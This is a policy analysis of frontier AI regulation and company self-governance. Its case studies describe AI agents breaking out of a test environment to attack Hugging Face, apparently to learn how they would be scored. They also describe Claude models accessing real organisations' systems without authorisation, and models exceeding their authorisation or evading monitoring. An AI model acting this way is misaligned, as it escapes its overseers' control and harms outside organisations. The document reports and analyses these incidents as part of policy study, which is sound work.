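*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals: six state bills, the European code, the Seoul pledge of 2024 and a text that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Under all nine, developers are to write a safety framework, publish it (often with sensitive parts removed), assess the risks of their models, and reduce those risks. The leading companies' policies covered all four steps before any of the laws applied.

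The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties: evaluating their models, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that choose not to sign the code must still comply with the Act.

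The table sets the rules beside the Seoul pledge, the nearest thing to a common company practice before the laws.

| Rules | Safety framework | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside evaluation | Whistleblower protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul pledge | Promised | None | Optional | None |
| California's SB 53 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Company discloses whether it used any | Yes |
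| New York's RAISE Act | Required | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Company discloses whether it used any | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Required | Same as California | Required | Yes |

Lawmakers took the framework from the companies and added most of the other rules. Reporting deadlines matter because without them a company would decide when, or whether, to tell a government that something had gone wrong. The European code gives companies ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The American 24-hour rule applies when the danger is still ahead and a warning could help someone.

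Lawmakers also added penalties. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the companies concerned. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

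Legislators originally wanted to require more. SB 1047, an earlier California bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have put duties on auditors and operators of large computing clusters. The industry fought it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. No newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown requirement. Independent audit requirements nearly disappeared too. California cut one from SB 53, and New York's legislators dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

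CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed and that the ones resembling industry practice became law. The drafts are better evidence for this than timing alone, because they show legislators proposing requirements and withdrawing them after meeting resistance. But they don't show which objection persuaded anyone. Newsom, for instance, justified his veto of SB 1047 partly by arguing that it ignored small models that might be just as dangerous, so part of his objection was that the bill covered too little.

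Illinois is the main exception. Its legislators kept outside evaluation mandatory, so a state can sometimes require more than the industry already does. But the idea was more familiar to companies by then, which may have helped Illinois. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the European code, which requires outside evaluation unless the model closely resembles one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

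The laws differ more in whom they cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers that pass the revenue threshold and have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is a tenth of that, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. California's legislators considered and then dropped a weaker version of this power, under which the attorney general would have needed their permission.

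Outsiders have trouble checking which developers' models exceed the American threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above it, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and CSIS inferred that the state laws would cover only those two developers. That is probably wrong, since Anthropic has published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. Because developers became more secretive after GPT-4, Epoch can only estimate the computing power used to train most models, so a legal test that seems objective depends on what developers report about themselves.

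CSIS argues that the rules in the four similar laws evolved together, with many of the same people involved, rather than independently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the European code's measures for reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani, who led work on the transparency index, helped run another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Some of the advocacy groups active on both sides of the Atlantic shared funders, and the same few companies lobbied everywhere.

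This overlap weakens the claim that companies simply wrote the laws. Academics and advocates with no authority over a frontier model helped draft rules on two continents. But they had the most influence where companies had already shown that a practice could work. When they asked for something most companies hadn't tried, such as a full shutdown capability, they usually didn't get it.

The federal government could still undo much of this. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome ones with a light national standard. CSIS hopes that Congress will build on what the states have in common. If it did, the four shared duties would be the most likely to survive, and Illinois's evaluation requirement would be among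 the most likely to be dropped.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

Gallagher's complaint that Anthropic keeps one framework for SB 53 and another for itself is accurate. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said openly that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a separate, voluntary policy that could go beyond the law's requirements.

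SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework, so an ambitious promise creates much more legal risk than a vague one.

A reasonable defence of the arrangement is that if the law covered everything a company published about safety, its lawyers would probably cut the voluntary policy down to the legal minimum, and the public would lose the more detailed document. Even so, the statute enforces only the less demanding of the two documents. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying more of the content themselves, but they would need to know what a good framework contains.

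Anthropic's proposal for legislators is separate from both frameworks. The company offered it in 2025, while the states were debating their bills. CSIS counts the proposal and the Seoul pledge as the two lightest of the nine, and was surprised that the proposal left out measures to protect model weights from theft, which all the others include. Anthropic's own policy has long included such measures, so in this respect the company asked legislators to require less than it promised voluntarily.

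### How companies influence policy

The drafts of a bill don't record private meetings or explain why legislators found an argument convincing. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) tried to learn about both in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by interviewing people close to the process. Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with Europeans, one of them British. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

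Wei asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and which companies were trying to influence it. He then showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. His colleagues sorted the answers into 15 categories. The table shows the four that came up most often and one that hardly came up.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
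| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events for policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom policymakers listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to share with officials and what to withhold | 9 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of a regulator or standards committee | 1 |

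Agenda-setting most closely matches how safety frameworks became law. Interviewees said companies can set the default standards, measurements and approaches that regulators start from. A company doesn't need to lobby against a stricter rule if legislators start from its own policy and ask how much of it to require. The former congressional staffer said large companies may also want their existing practices written into law so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

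According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In the same year, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry. These figures measure access, and a company that held many meetings may still have failed to persuade officials.

The interview counts are similarly limited because they record how many people considered a channel important but don't measure how much it changed policy. Showing interviewees a prepared list may have prompted them to mention channels they would otherwise have forgotten. The team also chose its experts partly through referrals and convenience, and interviewed them before any of the state laws existed. The study is good evidence of what informed observers worried about in early 2024, but only indirect evidence about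 SB 53.

The study's definition of regulatory capture requires both industry influence and harm to the public, so a law that copies company practice isn't captured if the practice is good. Industry fairly clearly influenced the removal of audits from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, at least in New York. Whether the removal harmed the public depends on how much the audits would have found and what they would have cost, which nobody has measured.

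Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy was captured at the time. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which is what critics of AI regulation usually mean by capture. One of the three thought this made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

Companies can write rules more directly through Europe's technical standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies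 or consultancies. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so a majority of seats doesn't give companies a majority of votes. But the drafters settle many details that never come to a vote, and campaigners rarely have the money or staff to attend years of technical meetings. The Code of Practice matters more for frontier models, since the committee's work mainly concerns particular uses of AI.

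In a 2025 paper on what they call "anti-regulatory AI", Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use protective technology to hold off regulators. Techniques such as encryption and synthetic data can place a company's handling of personal information outside existing privacy rules. Safety evaluations and alignment methods (ways of training a model to behave as intended) can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

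They are right that a legislator who sees companies already testing their models may decide that a law is unnecessary. Their argument is less convincing as a general account of safety work, because the same tests can give a legislator something concrete to require. This is how the published framework became law in three states. A technique might discourage a law or become the basis for one, depending on whether a government later makes it compulsory and lets someone other than the company check the results.

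### The need for company expertise

Regulators can't write sensible rules for frontier AI without talking to the companies that build it, because those companies have the models, the computing power and many of the people who understand both. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable because it gives officials technical knowledge and a clearer view of what companies are doing.

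*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, reports that some of the White House aides working on AI policy in 2026 had to learn about the technology as they went along, and asked people in the industry how things worked. Officials who depend on the industry in this way can hardly tell whether an explanation leaves out something important.

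A company's expertise is a better reason to consult it than to let it decide. A company can explain how a test for biological risk works, and a regulator can then decide what result is acceptable and who should run the test. This works only if the regulator has some expertise of its own. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for researchers, and access to models and computing power for people outside the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing body, already has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The agreements are voluntary, so the center sees only what the companies agree to show it.

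### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026 three frontier companies began planning their own body to write and check standards. They had first wanted the government to supervise it, and the White House had failed earlier that year to agree on something more modest.

In May the White House prepared an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review the most powerful models before their release. Companies had pushed to cut this to 14 days, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The night before the planned signing, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, raised concerns that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory. He phoned the president the next morning, and Trump called off the signing.

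Accounts differ over who else intervened. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credits Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, as well as Sacks, with derailing the order. Musk and Meta said the president spoke to them only after he had decided. Trump signed a slimmer, voluntary order in June. Sacks's worry was well founded, because safety frameworks had also begun as voluntary commitments.

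On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the body choose a set of tests and treat any model above certain scores as a frontier model. Companies would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a requirement. The body would update its tests every three months, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

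His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules can't simply leave and keep trading.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei favoured a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary review, perhaps partly because he hoped to move fast. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted his proposed watchdog working before the end of the year.

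The administration took up the idea in a draft executive order, which called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected in separate conversations with Trump. They questioned who would run the organisation and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal. Trump didn't agree to the plan. Vice President JD Vance found it suspicious that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse.

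The objection has some force, because whoever defines a frontier model decides which companies face the tests, and companies that help fund the body might influence the definition. Wei and colleagues list influence over private regulators among their 15 channels, but they also warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when it suits them. Nvidia sells chips to firms racing to build larger models, and Meta would have had to accept standards that its rivals had helped design. Their success in stopping the order was also an example of industry influence on policy, and it left no binding rule, the outcome most of Wei's interviewees had feared in 2024.

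On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who was writing them. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

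The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later in September that the three companies planned to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, adds that the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

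According to the same summary, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and work out how companies should keep their existing voluntary promises. The planners hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the federal testing center. They expected to exempt Meta and many open-source developers from the first evaluations, though those developers' models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

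The planners discussed two people from outside the companies as possible scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit where METR began. They hadn't yet approached everyone on their list, so they may not have asked Barnes or Christiano. If either accepted, one of the people behind the first safety frameworks would help set the standards for judging such frameworks.

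Antitrust law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to delay their products can violate it even when their motive is safety, which is why Amodei asked for a narrow exemption in September. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions while they lobbied for new rules. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or protecting their lead against competitors (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). His warning applies most clearly to an agreement about when to release models, which would restrict competition much more than a shared format for incident reports.

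None of the three companies had announced a launch by early December 2026, and no major news outlet had reported one. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy but remained Google DeepMind's chair.

The plan lost its most important feature when the government dropped out. FINRA can rely on a federal agency and compulsory membership, and the nuclear industry's institute was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had explained what the new authority could do to a company that broke its rules. The authority could still be useful, because common tests would make companies easier to compare and legislators could name its certified auditors in a statute. Without outside backing, however, it would probably resemble the early chemical industry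 programme more than FINRA.

Trump chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Meta and Nvidia signed although their chief executives had opposed the industry-funded regulator. They may have done so because the accord involves some outside checking but gives their rivals no control over it.

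### Using market access without frontier companies

Most countries have no frontier company of their own to regulate, but foreign companies have customers there. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread when foreign companies adopt them worldwide to keep selling in Europe. A manufacturer might remove a banned chemical from every version of a product because running two production lines would cost more. Bradford distinguishes this from cases where foreign governments copy the rule into their own law.

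She gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large enough that companies won't abandon it. The government must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. Those rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies the rest. They must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, rather than capital. It must also be impractical or costly for the company to follow different standards in different places.

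| Bradford's condition | European Union | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large market | Met, with about 450 million people | Weak, with about 28 million |
| Capacity to enforce | Partly met, by a new AI Office | Planned |
| Strict rules | Mostly met | Unclear until the government publishes a bill |
| Target that can't move | Met, because the rules follow the customers | Met for the same reason |
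| One standard everywhere | Partly met | Partly met |

The last condition is the hardest to judge for AI. A company normally trains one main model for the whole world, so if a European rule leads it to test that model more thoroughly or guard its weights better, customers elsewhere benefit too. Other duties are easy to confine to one region. A company can report incidents only to the governments that require it. It can also withhold a product from one market, as Meta did in 2024 when it denied EU-based companies a licence for its new image-reading Llama models.

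An importing country can also lose access to frontier models for reasons it doesn't control. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. A state that threatens to exclude a model has less bargaining power if the American government may cut off access first.

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why American and European rules came to look alike. It points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order came before the final AI Act and supplied the idea of a computing threshold, which European negotiators then used as a benchmark. This is a good objection to the claim that American states copied Europe. It is less relevant to whether companies apply the European code worldwide, since answering that would require evidence about their testing and security outside Europe.

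Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government wants a law requiring safety and security protections from every frontier AI company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

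The plan borrows heavily from other sources, including the companies' own practice of publishing frameworks. The government's more immediate source was a parliamentary committee. Piper Alderman found that each of the plan's six duties matches a recommendation in a letter the committee sent the prime minister on 12 October. The government hasn't published a bill, a starting date or a definition of a frontier company. It also hasn't decided how much access independent evaluators would get, or whether the regulator could use an incident report against the company that filed it.

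Australia is too small to have much of a Brussels effect by itself. If it demanded something expensive that no larger market required, a company would lose little by delaying its next model there. But most of the announced duties resemble ones that companies already face in California or Europe, so complying in Australia should cost them relatively little, and they would gain little by leaving. Australia's realistic opportunity is to enforce an emerging standard more firmly than others do. Requiring independent evaluation would go beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a company that had already arranged it for Illinois or the European code could give Australia the same results.

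Smaller countries could also act together. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU jointly called for international oversight of frontier AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a coalition of governments willing to regulate. By early December, Britain's main achievement was a set of principles, not meant to shape future regulation, that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies helped King Charles launch at Buckingham Palace. A coalition would meet Bradford's condition of market size far more easily than Australia could alone. To use that advantage, its members would have to agree on one set of duties and be willing to go without a new model if a company refused them.

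## What individual cases show about outside pressure

In the second half of 2026, some frontier companies changed course within weeks after a hacked company, outside researchers and some of the frontier companies' own employees made those companies' problems public. A new law can take years to change how a company behaves. Studying one case closely can reveal who acted first and what they knew at the time. But we can't observe what OpenAI, for example, would have done without the pressure, so most of these changes have more than one possible explanation.

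### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Intruders broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI published its account in a technical report in August.

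*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a brief on the incident by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Hugging Face's disclosure may have prompted that audit, since OpenAI reached its conclusion only four days later. But the timing is also consistent with OpenAI having already begun the audit for its own reasons.

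Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI, but its disclosure started this sequence and put the attack on record before OpenAI could decide how much to reveal. It didn't need a view on AI safety to do this, since companies often disclose break-ins regardless of who is behind them.

The effect on Anthropic is easier to trace. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This is fairly good evidence that one company's disclosure changed another's conduct, because Anthropic looked for the same kind of problem OpenAI had just admitted and published embarrassing results. Axios later reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun an industry-wide inquiry before OpenAI's disclosure. If Anthropic knew about the inquiry,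 it may also have wanted to find any problems before the investigators did.

On 26 August OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate reports. Two of the investigators worked at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The investigators reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave the team two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

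*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by researchers at GovAI, notes that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators' report therefore supports the claim that the incident was serious more strongly than the claim that OpenAI had found everything.

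By then OpenAI had already announced, on 18 August, that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The outside report can't have caused the first pause, because it was published eight days after the announcement, though the investigators may have shared findings with OpenAI earlier. The incident is the most likely cause. But OpenAI also had another reason for caution. On 7 August it had said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the highest level of cyber danger in OpenAI's own framework.

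In late September, OpenAI ordered a broader stop, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the trigger was a 20 September incident in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

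These decisions required a much larger sacrifice from OpenAI than publishing a report did. The immediate evidence for them came from inside the company, and no outsider had the power to order either one. Outside pressure may still have changed how OpenAI responded to such evidence. In May, its engineers saw unauthorised traffic, but training continued. In September, one agent's contact with a chatbot reportedly led to a broad pause. Between those dates, the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, a senator opened an investigation, and Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. But OpenAI had also learned what such traffic could mean, and its models had become more capable, so it might have reacted more strongly in September even without outside pressure.

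The incident also gave public authorities material they could use. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about it to the US Senate on 30 September. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

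### Embedded evaluators

METR had tried working inside frontier companies before any chief executive promised to let evaluators in. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several that the company hadn't known about. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each lent OpenAI a researcher for a similar exercise, separate from the Hugging Face investigation.

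The exercise at OpenAI was useful, but the company controlled what the public learned from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted (Soni and Mehraj, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this.

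Similar terms applied to ordinary testing. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its summary.

On 12 September, Amodei committed to admitting evaluators on a lasting basis and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman made a matching promise the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access".

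Agreeing on terms was harder. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks told Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports.

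By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The shift began before Reuters published its story, so bad press doesn't explain it well, unless the reporters' questions were enough to prompt it. A better explanation is that Amodei had made a specific promise in public and needed an evaluator whose approval people would trust. METR was able to bargain because it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August.

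OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular project. Apollo, for example, is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The table compares the programme's terms with what Charnock and colleagues recommended in September.

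| | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Continuous | Amodei promised a lasting arrangement | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Information | The same as employees doing similar work | Close to that, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records, and no access to internal Slack messages |
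| Talking to staff | Interviews, meetings and messaging | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff, but may ask for others |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Varies, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |

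OpenAI's terms fall clearly short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out to NPR that an employee who couldn't read colleagues' messages or speak freely to most of them would struggle to do their job (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

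OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised so much more in September.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors good choices and the projects valuable. His main objection is that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires less than the pledge, so a company can report success by measuring itself against the accord.

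The case therefore supports only part of the race-to-the-top argument. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise within hours, but two months later it had copied much less of the practice. Anthropic's arrangement is also recent. It has three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator with the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

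Financial ties between evaluators and the companies they examine are another problem. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines. There is a similar doubt about Goodfire's work at OpenAI, because OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings.

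Evaluators can criticise a company without losing their access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies when it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One reader commented that the companies could have left that process silently at any time, and that an evaluator in METR's position needs the relationship more than the companies do.

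Even an evaluator with excellent access can't stop a release. Outsiders at most laboratories can only ask, warn or publish, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluation schemes "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement and became compulsory later.

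### Government testers

The British government's AI Security Institute has no general legal right to examine a model before release, so it too relies on companies to give it access. It has more to offer them than most evaluators. It recruited technical staff from leading laboratories, and as part of a government it can draw on official knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need a company's business. Companies may also want to show the government that voluntary testing works before it considers making testing compulsory.

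OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It listed the British and American institutes among the bodies it worked with on such tests. Early access matters because a company can act on a finding more easily before it has committed to a launch date.

In two cases from 2025, government testing led a company to change its safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* says the British institute sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some of the reports led OpenAI to fix its software or retrain the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a broader change. After the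 government testers found a general way around its protections, Anthropic restructured them to address the whole class of weakness instead of fixing the single example.

These cases are better evidence of influence than most cases of companies copying each other, because a specific finding led to a specific repair. But the accounts come from the companies, and they chose which findings to describe. The repairs also served the companies' interests, since a company that has already decided to block help with biological weapons will usually want to know where the block fails. Neither account describes the institute delaying a release or persuading a company to adopt a goal it didn't already have.

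METR's position is similar in this respect, but a government could later make access compulsory, as Illinois has done for outside audits.

### Employees

Companies compete for researchers, which gives researchers a kind of power that outsiders lack. They used it successfully at OpenAI in May 2024. The company had been telling departing employees that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a permanent promise not to criticise it. Vox revealed the practice, and within about a week OpenAI apologised, released most former employees from the promise and said it would remove the clause from its standard paperwork (NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*).

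It is hard to find another explanation for that reversal. No law had just changed and no rival had adopted a new policy, but the publicity would have made hiring harder. OpenAI also gave up a useful deterrent, because former employees could now criticise it without losing money.

Employees had less success with OpenAI's priorities. In the same month, Jan Leike, who helped lead its team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team one year after announcing it. Setting aside a share of its researchers and computing power demands more of the company than deleting a contract clause, and is harder for outsiders to check.

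*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees, launched in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatories, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Two months later Amodei titled his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "Pace" is an unusual verb for slowing AI development, so he probably took it from the letter, or both texts got the word from the same conversations inside the companies.

The executives' endorsements make the letter harder to interpret as pressure. They presumably made signing safer, which would have raised the number of signatures. They also suggest that the executives already agreed with much of the letter, or found it convenient to seem to agree. A company can endorse a general call for the industry to slow down without slowing down itself, and can use the call to explain why it won't act alone. OpenAI's pauses began in August, but the Hugging Face attack, which happened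 in the same month as the letter, explains them better.

An employee gives up much more by resigning than by signing. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

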